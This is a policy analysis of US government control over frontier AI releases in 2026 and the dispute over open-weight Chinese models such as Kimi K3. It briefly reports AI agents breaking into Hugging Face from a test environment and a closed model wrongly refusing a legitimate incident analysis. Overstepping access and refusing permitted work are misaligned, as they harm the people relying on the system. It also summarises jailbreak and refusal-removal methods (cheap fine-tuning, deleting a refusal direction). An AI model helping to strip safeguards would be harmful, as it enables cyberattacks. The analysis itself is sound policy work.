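The laws on deepfakes and chatbots went through legislatures, where each group could read the text and bargain over it. Congress had passed no law to control the release of frontier models. Yet between late April and early July 2026, an administration that had always rejected licensing stopped Anthropic from widening access to one model, led it to withdraw two, and persuaded OpenAI to delay a full launch. The White House continued to call its system voluntary.

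### Mythos and the cancelled signing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable of cyberattacks that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a $100 million programme to help defenders prepare. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of the programme, according to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026).

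The White House cited no law authorizing its refusal. The AI policy blogger thezvi doubted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House had legal authority over the decision, but thought Anthropic was wise to comply rather than test this. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give important European firms access to Mythos, and Anthropic wanted to agree. The refusal therefore kept some allied companies from using Mythos to check their own systems.

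The *New York Times* then reported that the White House was considering reviewing models before release. It attributed the shift partly to the departure of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI "czar". Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken over his duties. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in early May to let CAISI examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. CAISI's tests were for information only, and a model could not formally fail them.

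Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have invited developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The draft explicitly ruled out licensing, preclearance and penalties, but Sacks still objected by telephone in the hours before the signing ceremony, and Trump cancelled the event. Trump said the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China". Sacks had long distrusted the case for such rules, and in October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". On 29 May Lee concluded that federal AI safety regulation was on indefinite hold, but Trump signed a revised order on 2 June.

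### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. BGR's note called the framework "a workable starting point".

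Under the text, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. News reports often described the period as 30 days before public release.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Politico called the cut from 90 days to 30 "the AI industry's latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, criticised the order for still letting companies release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

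Analysts disagreed about whether the scheme would cover too little or become compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models narrowly. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the newsletter writer hightechir expected companies to feel they had little choice but to take part. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the early partners, so taking part could become a commercial advantage. The administration's next action after early June made a compulsory scheme much more likely.

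### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive issued on national security grounds. Anthropic had to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users. The directive applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, which it said was necessary to ensure compliance.

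The government had not technically ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out, but officials probably expected one. An official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. From this, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the government wanted to block Fable for Americans too and had used export controls because they were available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

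The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

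Anthropic also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. It argued that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its product, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But the administration published nothing that would let an outsider check which of them was right.

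### OpenAI's delayed launch

Later in June, Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Unlike Semafor, OpenAI did not mention government approval of users, and said only that it had told the government who the partners were.

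On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days because of a government request with no stated legal basis. It may have shared the government's concern, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best-known product overnight. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every later model.

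The two cases show different kinds of control. Anthropic had already released Fable, so the June directive was closer to blocking power. The handling of GPT-5.6 was closer to licensing because OpenAI waited for officials before the general release. These cases don't prove that every frontier developer had to wait for permission, but other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a request was risky.

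### A framework that nobody outside could read

The June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that a few days before the deadline it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really refuse. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that an official had announced the framework was finished. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

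Large developers had seen the framework by September, but officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. The secrecy gives large developers an advantage, even if no company asked for it, because a developer that knows the criteria can plan its tests and launch date around them. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

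Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He then imagines them holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He gives no evidence that either has happened.

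### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By the autumn the White House seemed to be moving back towards self-regulation. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of protection: internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers and against models that break into other systems; an internal team to check that the controls work; an outside auditor; and a board committee to review compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described this as a turn away from the June order, because the companies would check themselves. Trump called the accord "morally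 binding", though it has no legal force. The administration was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon technology official, and the group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what the government should do.

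Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared AI with aviation, saying the government had promoted the industry and safety together. The comparison is odd for an opponent of new regulation, because an American airliner needs a federal certificate before it can carry passengers.

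Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026).

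The companies would therefore choose the auditors before finishing the standards. Illinois's own audit requirement starts in 2028, and its law specifies what an auditor must examine and report. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline under the accord. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had said in October that competition and the profit motive made self-policing inadequate, MeriTalk reported.

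### How this differs from a statutory licence

| | A well-drafted licensing law | The White House's system |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anyone can read which models need a licence and what standard they must meet | The benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Technical testing | Every covered model takes comparable tests | CAISI tests by agreement, but a reported jailbreak prompted the Fable directive |
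| Deadlines | Officials must decide within a fixed time | The order allows up to 30 days' early access, while the Fable suspension had no public end date |
| Appeal | The developer gets written reasons and can go to court | The June order creates no enforceable rights, and officials announced no way to appeal |
| Equal treatment | The same rules apply to competitors | Anthropic received an order, OpenAI received a request, and many open developers could not see the framework |

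The comparison is slightly too favorable to licensing, since an actual statute might have been as vague as Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline. But Congress would have had to debate any gaps in public, and a court could have interpreted the final text.

Challenging the White House's system in court would be difficult because American export-control law exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules for suing agencies, although a company can still raise constitutional objections. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Dean Ball urging lawyers to prepare such cases. Ball asked who besides the developers would have standing to sue, and thought it should matter that the product is a *language* model. Courts have sometimes let officials review films before release, but only with short deadlines and quick access to a judge. As far as the public record shows, the directive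 against Anthropic included neither.

Some safety advocates worried that a victory on free-speech grounds would also prevent milder regulation. Ball thought this unlikely, partly because he prefers rules on the companies to rules on the models.

The administration's history with Anthropic made it hard not to suspect unequal treatment. Since February the two had been in a legal fight over military use of the company's models, and the Defense Department was trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws as Fable. OpenAI agreed to limit its release when officials asked and Anthropic did not, which could be an innocent explanation for at least some of the difference in treatment. Published criteria would have made it possible to tell whether that was the reason.

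### The security case for acting quickly

A model that can find software flaws helps attackers immediately, while defenders need time to write and install fixes. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that AI had cut the time between breaking into an organisation and stealing its most valuable data from days to minutes. An export-control directive can take effect the same evening, whereas new legislation could take years. The official who spoke to Axios said the model should stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which could happen within a few weeks.

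Officials may also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help others copy it. This is a stronger reason to classify a benchmark than to leave the framework unpublished, because the government could publish its deadlines and an appeal procedure without helping attackers.

The main problem with the security case is that some of the administration's decisions worked against it. Limiting Glasswing made Mythos less likely to be stolen or misused, but it also left more companies unable to use it. The June directive cut off allies who were already using Mythos to find flaws in important systems, as Hendrix (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Only a week earlier, Trump had issued a national security memorandum meant to stop any company from switching off AI that American forces depend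 on. The French politician Bruno Retailleau concluded that a nation relying on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Ball called the directive "baffling" because the administration had been loosening its controls on chip sales to China.

The July attack on Hugging Face made the danger more concrete, but it began in a test environment, so a rule on public releases would not have stopped it. Quick action on that kind of risk would have to cover what companies do with models internally.

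### Who objected, and what they wanted

Many people who favour government power over dangerous models disliked how the White House used it. Transformer said a licensing regime might be necessary but called this "the worst version of one", because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote in *Just Security* that the June order had "stopped at the trailhead" by not making its framework binding. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to let the president restrict a model only temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

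Free-market critics raised similar objections to arbitrary power but mostly wanted the government to have less power. Neil Chilson, a technology lawyer, thought blocking Glasswing's expansion had done little harm in itself. He worried about the precedent because he thought informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. An Abundance Institute analyst warned that requiring approval before release would slow deployment and raise barriers to entry under any president, and asked Congress for a national framework. Adam Thierer called the Fable directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", but also blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls. Yann LeCun was harsher, accusing Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering".

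Part of Trump's movement wanted him to go much further. In an open letter, the conservative group Humans First asked for an executive order requiring safety tests before the release of the most capable models. According to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*, Steve Bannon and Humans First's Amy Kremer signed it, as did two people from safety groups, the Future of Life Institute's Jason Van Beek and the Alliance for Secure AI's Brendan Steinhauser. The signers compared the tests with government oversight of aviation and nuclear technology, and said they did not trust companies to police themselves.

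Bannon and Van Beek had also opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws, so the letter extended an existing alliance to a harder question. The letter's proposal is legally weak because aviation and nuclear regulators work under statutes, while a president who ordered compulsory testing without one would probably have to stretch some other power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Section 3(c) of the June order also weighed against compulsory testing.

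Anthropic objected to the procedure. Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. After the directive, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI complied and made no comparable public argument about the law. Altman said only that the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could.

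The companies disagreed about what they wanted even before the directive. Some executives told the White House in the spring that too much oversight would slow American firms in their competition with China, according to the *New York Times*. But a slow, predictable review is easier to plan around than a letter that arrives on a Friday afternoon, both for a developer that expects to pass and for the customers who built products on its model.

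## Open-weight models: the 2024 federal inquiry and the Kimi K3 dispute of 2026

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when the Commerce Department intervened in June 2026, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public. Five weeks later the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. The model came close to the best American models on several tests. Officials discussed restricting Chinese models, and several hundred companies signed letters against restrictions.

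### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, which are easy to remove. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 by training the model a little further. The next year Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in the models' internal activity, and that deleting it largely stopped the refusals without retraining. Larger models cost more to alter, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, still puts the price at a few thousand dollars of computing for a leading model from the Chinese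 developer Zhipu.

A model's resistance to clever prompts therefore matters much less once its weights are public. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

Nobody can monitor or recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and the copies are hard to trace because users can rename them and build them into other products.

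Public weights can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Researchers need weights as well. Arditi and colleagues could study how refusals work only because they had the weights, although their finding also gave everyone an easier way to disable refusals.

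Developers might be able to publish weights more safely by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological weapons when training some fairly small models, and the models then resisted long attempts to teach them that material. They could still use it when a user supplied it in the prompt. Filtering will probably work less well against cyberattacks, because a model that can find and fix flaws in code already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

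### Marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

Opponents of restrictions usually want to judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, ordinary software and existing models. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess this. An analyst starts with a particular threat, asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence of what open models add. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the earlier research on open-model risks had skipped some of these steps.

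Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, for example, jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, averaged 11 steps. K3's marginal contribution was therefore about six steps for a criminal who already had GLM-5.2 and 17 for one who had no AI.

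The conclusion can therefore depend on the baseline. If regulators compare each release only with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody judged unacceptable. If they always compare with a world without AI, they will blame each new model for dangers that existed before it. A reasonable compromise might be to fix a baseline date and update it only when defences have caught up.

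The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps in the same test. The difference was larger in another test, which used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the American developers' filters to measure what the models could do. An ordinary attacker would have to get past those filters, whereas K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, so K3's practical disadvantage for that attacker was probably smaller than the difference in scores. Nobody was defending the simulated network, which also made the attack easier than a real one.

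In an earlier analysis, the British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks Americans can no longer count on a six-month lead over China. It cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. That five-month gap is within the British range, so it looks more like the existing trend than a sudden collapse of the American lead. The finding is still awkward for the White House's control of releases, which had kept Mythos from many companies for less than half a year when a comparable model became free to download.

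### The 2024 inquiry

The federal government first studied these questions at length under President Biden. His October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to examine the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models and to recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received more than 300.

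Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed restrictions, as they later did in the fight over SB 1047. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also defended open models. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, led a joint letter from academics and campaigners in favour of openness. OpenAI wrote that both open releases and access through a developer's own service had a place. Some safety advocates wanted the government to be ready to restrict future models that could help people make weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Most of the disagreement was about later models, because few participants thought those of early 2024 were dangerous enough to ban.

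The NTIA's report of July 2024 concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out future restrictions either. It recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, including how their capabilities compare with those of closed ones, check that evidence against set thresholds, and act if the risks exceeded them. By then the European Union had given open-source models a partial exemption, and California legislators were still arguing about fine-tuned copies under SB 1047.

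The advice to monitor was sensible for 2024, but an agency that discovers a danger by testing published weights is too late to prevent their release. Monitoring can give useful warning only if officials study closed models and assume that open ones will match them some months later. Officials would also have to agree on the thresholds beforehand and publish results quickly. A former State Department official writes in a second article on Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do.

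President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration was at least as friendly to open weights as Biden's had been. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for better access to computing for startups and academics. The plan favored open models mainly for competitive reasons, saying that American ones could become standards in business and research around the world and so have strategic value. It also told the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for signs of Communist Party influence. The administration had endorsed open weights on the assumption that the important ones would be American, which looked doubtful a year later.

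### Kimi K3 and the distillation charge

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. In blind comparisons, people preferred its work on the visible parts of websites to that of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Scientific American reported that high demand led Moonshot to stop taking new subscriptions within days. Moonshot conceded, however, that K3 had not matched the top proprietary models overall, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

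On 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model so far. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Most people who use K3 will therefore go through a hosting company, which governments can regulate. A foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could still rent or buy the hardware to run its own copy.

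American officials attacked how Moonshot had built the model. To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions and trains a new model on the answers, which costs far less than training from scratch. Companies regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones without objection. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this.

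Earlier in the year Anthropic had written to legislators accusing the Chinese firms Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, according to Hürriyet Daily News. After K3's launch Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable and had trained K3 on Nvidia servers that American export rules bar from China, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Beijing promised to retaliate against any penalties on Chinese AI companies, Shepard and Eastland reported.

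Moonshot had little time to collect Fable's answers and train K3 on them, as it was accused of doing, because the export-control directive had kept Fable offline for nearly three of the five weeks before K3's launch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably contributed nothing. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagrees about Fable and calls distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story", though nowhere near all of it.

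The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than at general tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so there would have been few useful answers to copy. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that the gap between K3 and the leading American models is now too narrow for distillation alone to explain, and gives much of the credit to China's own talent and resources. Moonshot or its suppliers may well have copied some answers from earlier Claude models, but the public evidence does not show that K3 depended on them.

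### Talk of a ban and the startups' letter

Officials considered measures short of a complete ban, including limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also studied putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a government licence to access their technology. Just Security lists further ideas from July 2026, such as emergency economic powers and letters from financial regulators.

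On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association sent a letter from 179 startups to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The startups wrote that losing access to foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence" and entrench the largest American developers. They asked for strong American open-weight models and continued access to the open models already available worldwide, Herald Business reported. They also argued that a ban on downloads would not stop the models from spreading. According to Politico, this was the first time Silicon Valley's startups had organised to take a position on one of the administration's core AI policies.

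Suhail Doshi, the founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies instantly and said, "It's great for Anthropic." His prediction is probably exaggerated, because most startups could switch to an American model, though perhaps to a worse or more expensive one. But dependence on Chinese models does seem widespread. In a July letter to Lutnick, the office of Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. That figure seems high, and it doesn't measure how important the models are to each startup. Cotton treated the models' popularity as a strategic danger, while the startups used it to show how much a ban would hurt.

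The White House called reports of a ban "baseless speculation". Politico's sources said senior officials had discussed the issue on 20 July but had not seriously considered an outright ban.

### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

Two days after the startups' letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a second letter in his first post on X. Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full text, records more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Y Combinator signed both letters.

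The signatories argued that open weights save organisations from training their own models or paying frontier prices for simple tasks. They also thought open models encourage competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that developers cannot control weights once they are published, but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They wanted the government to expand access to computing, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as a normal technique and proposed narrower legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying.

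The weakest part of the letter is its comparison with open-source software. Outsiders can spot mistakes in software by reading its code, but nobody can read a model's trillions of weights that way. Outsiders can test open weights more thoroughly than a closed service, which is valuable, but any flaw they find will remain in every copy that users do not update.

The letter also never mentions China. The startups had explicitly asked for access to foreign models, whereas a company could sign the second letter to seek freedom for American open models and still support restrictions on Chinese ones. This vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures. It also avoided an awkward association with Xi Jinping, who had recently praised open AI and criticised restrictions in similar terms. Fortune (2026) wrote that the similarity complicated the coalition's message, especially because Huang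 had called Chinese models "excellent".

### Why Anthropic did not sign

In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought this danger would be the same whether or not that government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it kept secret. He also worried about misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thought open weights increase that risk, but that the attackers would probably be terrorists and hackers rather than legitimate American businesses. Banning those businesses from using Chinese models would therefore, in his view, mostly protect companies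 like his own from competition.

Amodei also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against large-scale distillation. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to have to pass safety tests before release. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

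He disagreed with the letter's claims about safety. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wanted testing to settle the question.

Testing all models by the same rules would still affect open developers more, much as Jeremy Howard had said of licensing in 2023. A closed developer can pass with a dangerous model if its filters work well, but a realistic test of an open model has to leave out any filters that users could remove. Amodei's best reply is that the difference in treatment reflects a difference in risk, which new training methods might narrow. He mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training models in separable parts. But his proposal might keep many open frontier models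 off the market, even without a ban on open models as a category.

American tests would also have little direct effect on Moonshot. Officials could stop American companies from hosting or selling an untested Chinese model, but the weights would remain available abroad. Just Security supports making access to the American market conditional on testing, and points out that China already does something similar. In China, a developer must pass a review by the internet regulator before offering a model to the public, although that review concerns political and other content.

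### Sacks, Ball and the charge of protectionism

David Sacks, still an influential adviser to Trump, argued that K3 proved the United States could not risk requiring approval for models. He complained that the country was "tying itself in knots" with proposals to review models before release, and blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture". Later he said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". He accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

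Sacks was right that an American licence would not bind Moonshot. But K3 is weak evidence that regulation had ended the American lead, because Congress had passed no licensing law and the White House had begun to restrict releases only that spring. Sacks's argument also counts against restrictions on Chinese models, and he was consistent in opposing those too.

Dean Ball, who by July 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued almost the opposite, although his 2025 proposals for private governance had been friendly to open models. He called open weights "inherently decelerationist", because a company has less reason to spend billions on a model if competitors can offer a similar one for free. If open weights came to dominate, he expected private investment to disappear and governments to provide AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism". *Open Models, Closed Minds*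 (2026), published on the free-market blog Truth on the Market, replied that both claims misunderstand how markets create value.

Ball's concern about investment is reasonable for companies that sell little besides access to their models, but less persuasive for chip makers and cloud companies, which can give a model away and earn money when customers run it. The House report lends his concern some support by describing Chinese open-weight developers as making heavy losses and relying on state funds. Some of these developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that they too find it difficult to finance free models.

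Ball also predicted that the administration would see no need for a ban. The AI Daily Brief paraphrases him as saying that the administration could tell agencies to create enough doubt about the legal risks of Chinese models that cautious companies would avoid them. Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit his new employer. Ball replied that he had not been recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). His forecast describes de facto regulation well. Companies would struggle to challenge a warning in court, and the largest banks and hospitals would probably obey it first.

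Critics of restrictions applied the word "protectionism" to several things. Amodei used it for bans on American businesses using Chinese models. Just Security went further and said that treating Chinese open models as too risky while approving American ones was a smokescreen for protectionism. The article argued that a company with a complaint about stolen technology should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, rather than have the government use national security powers on its behalf. It also described Amodei's stance on distillation as an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's open competitors. His post did not ask for a ban on models built by distillation, but severe sanctions on their developers could have much the same effect.

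### Positions and business models

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) doubted that principles explained much of the debate. The main participants' positions do mostly match what they sell.

| Company | Interest in open weights | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells the chips that every copy needs, and offers K3 on its own platform | Led the second letter |
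| Microsoft | Sells access to open models through its cloud, and has a stake in OpenAI | Signed at the start |
| Meta | Has long published model weights | Signed at the start |
| Google | Sells closed models, publishes the smaller Gemma models and hosts others | Signed later |
| Replit | Sells a coding service built on other companies' models | Signed |
| DoorDash | Runs some internal tasks on Kimi | Signed |
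| OpenAI | Earns most from closed models but has published some open ones | Signed later |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models and accuses Chinese developers of copying them | Did not sign |

Replit's president, Michele Catasta, openly welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. According to Lawfare, Palantir had already been urging customers to use open weights to "control their fate" after the withdrawal of Fable showed foreign customers how suddenly they could lose an American service. Nvidia has another reason to like open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its biggest customers, are trying to depend less on its chips.

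Self-interest explains some positions less clearly. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, as Anthropic does, yet they signed and Anthropic did not. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone to defend a business model that all three depend on. Google's cloud business and open Gemma models gave it a reason to sign. OpenAI had just had to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so it may have disliked officials deciding which models companies could use. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing".

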